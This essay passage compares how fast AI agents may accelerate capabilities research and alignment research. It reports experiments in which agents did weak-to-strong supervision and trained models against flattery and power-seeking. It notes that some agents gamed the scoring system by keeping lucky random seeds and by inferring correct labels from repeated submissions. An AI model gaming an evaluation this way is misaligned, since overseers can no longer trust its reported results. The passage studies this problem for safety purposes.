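Capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again, and a failed idea usually wastes only a training run. Alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they have to study substitutes such as honesty tests and weaker models. Carlsmith notes that researchers may not get a second attempt if a safety argument fails.

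An agent that is good at raising scores with familiar methods should therefore speed up capabilities research more. If a share s of a field's work becomes ten times faster and the rest continues at the old pace, the field as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/10)

Suppose that conservative agents can take over 90% of capabilities research but only half of alignment research:

| | Share that agents speed up | Overall speed-up | Time for a year's work |
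|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 90% | 5.3 times | 10 weeks |
| Alignment research | 50% | 1.8 times | 29 weeks |

The shares are invented, and the real ones may be closer together. Google DeepMind expects AI to accelerate both kinds of research at roughly similar rates in the near future, because both involve running experiments, creating datasets and building reward models. It considers the longer term hard to predict. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that alignment researchers spend much of their time on ordinary software engineering. In the LessWrong discussion, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

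Commercial pressure could also help automate the difficult parts of alignment research. Companies want AI that can do biology or plan a business, and those tasks also require judgement that a simple score does not capture. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but worries that the solutions will arrive only after developers have used AI to accelerate capabilities research.

### Alignment research by AI agents

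Experiments at Anthropic show how far agents can get when alignment research does have a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those imperfect labels. This stands in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

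(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. The teacher model had 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

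The comparison favours the agents, which worked for a combined 800 hours and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the lucky ones, or by changing one prediction at a time to work out the correct labels from the score. The team had not foreseen these tricks, which make the exact figure of 0.97 less informative than performance on new data.

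How varied the agents' ideas were depended on their instructions. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few families of methods, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction, the ideas stayed varied, and the agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score. The variety probably helped, but the assigned directions may also have been better starting points. Having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because those ideas also clustered around a few directions.

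Agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which recovered 0.75 of the gap, kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the stronger model grouped similar examples. Wen, Qiu and colleagues called this idea alien, though they considered most of the others simple and intuitive. Its components, such as comparing an example with its nearest neighbours, are standard, but the result suggests that the agents could do more than repeat what their supervisors would have tried.

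The researchers tried two methods on other tasks. The better one worked for checking both mathematics and code, while the other worked only for mathematics. They tested a third idea with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and it improved results by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. They suspect that they did not adapt the method well enough, but the result also fits their observation that the agents' ideas often exploit features of a particular dataset or model.

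The later experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which agents' methods beat safety researchers' ideas, tested more thoroughly whether improvements transfer. Across ten unwanted behaviours, the agents' best methods achieved between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward) of the possible improvement on the tests they were optimising. Models trained with the top method for each behaviour also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to nearly all the audits, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

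These agents relied heavily on the literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. This is some of the clearest evidence that research agents prefer popular methods. The preference was not rigid, since for two other behaviours the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization when it worked better.

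The literature probably also helped the AI researchers. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the initial literature review from a run on flattery, the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That comparison used only one run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the difference.

The two runs that required novel methods matched or beat the scores of ordinary runs. In the separate audits, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. Two cases are only enough to show that the agents' usual methods were not always the best available, and that unusual ones can be worse in ways the main score does not reveal.

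In another test, which resembled bootstrapping, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65% of the safety gap on the audits using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could optimise for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's production training must also address many problems outside those ten.

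Conventional agents can therefore do useful alignment research when someone else has defined the problem and built a good test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say their results may not extend to work that people find hard to judge. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because some failures will have no benchmark and others will appear only when an agent works for several days.

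Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding methods to designing evaluations. That would make the research harder to automate, at least for now, because METR got disappointing results when it asked models to design evaluations. An agent that optimises for a test someone else designed inherits that person's idea of what alignment means.

### Different rules for the two kinds of research

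How much a lack of new concepts would matter depends on what happens to capabilities research. The combinations look roughly like this:

| | AI designs stay familiar | AI designs change |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment research stays conventional** | Works if present methods hold up in much stronger systems | Tools and evidence apply to the previous kind of system |
| **Alignment research finds new concepts** | Researchers can test the concepts on systems they know | Researchers must understand new systems and new concepts at once |

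Current alignment methods might be enough if AI designs stay familiar, but familiar designs don't guarantee it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can reliably test these methods only on systems less capable than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch. The worst combination is conventional alignment research alongside radical capabilities research. Ordinary incentives could produce it, because companies can measure whether a new architecture is better but have no score to train on for better concepts of alignment.

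Conservatism that comes from training is also a fragile safeguard, since more training can remove it. For example, post-training alone made it much easier for GLM 5.3 to reach recent research ideas than it was for GLM 5.2. Developers who expect to benefit from originality will train for it, and they have little reason to check whether the earlier conservatism made the models safer.

A developer could instead try to make AI researchers conservative about capabilities but less conservative about alignment. For capabilities, an explicit rule would be more dependable than a model's habits. It could require every new design to keep its reasoning readable and work with existing interpretability tools, while allowing any other change. This rule would have excluded latent reasoning, which a general preference for familiar methods might allow. For alignment, a developer could assign agents different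 directions or require some proposals to be novel, as the Anthropic experiments did.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate, however. A method that helps a strong model learn from weak labels could make AI safer, but it could also help a company train more capable models when good labels are scarce. Carlsmith describes techniques for supervising AI on difficult tasks as central to both fields. An agent trained to be original in alignment research may also be original when someone asks it for a new model architecture. A rule that one company adopts also does not bind its competitors.

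Demski argues that the shared interest is a reason to work on making AI more truthful and coherent, even if that also makes it more capable. One commenter replied that bringing safety research and dangerous capabilities forward by the same amount gains nothing. On this view, making AI researchers less conservative would help only if it sped up alignment research more than everything else.

Within alignment research, relaxing conservatism may make more sense when agents propose ideas than when someone decides whether to rely on them. Little is lost when a strange proposal fails a small experiment, but a company could release a dangerous system if reviewers wrongly accept a strange safety argument. Reviewers should be strict about evidence, but they should not count familiarity as evidence. For instance, they could reject any safety assessment whose tests all depend on the same framework, which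 would give developers a reason to pay for research outside it.
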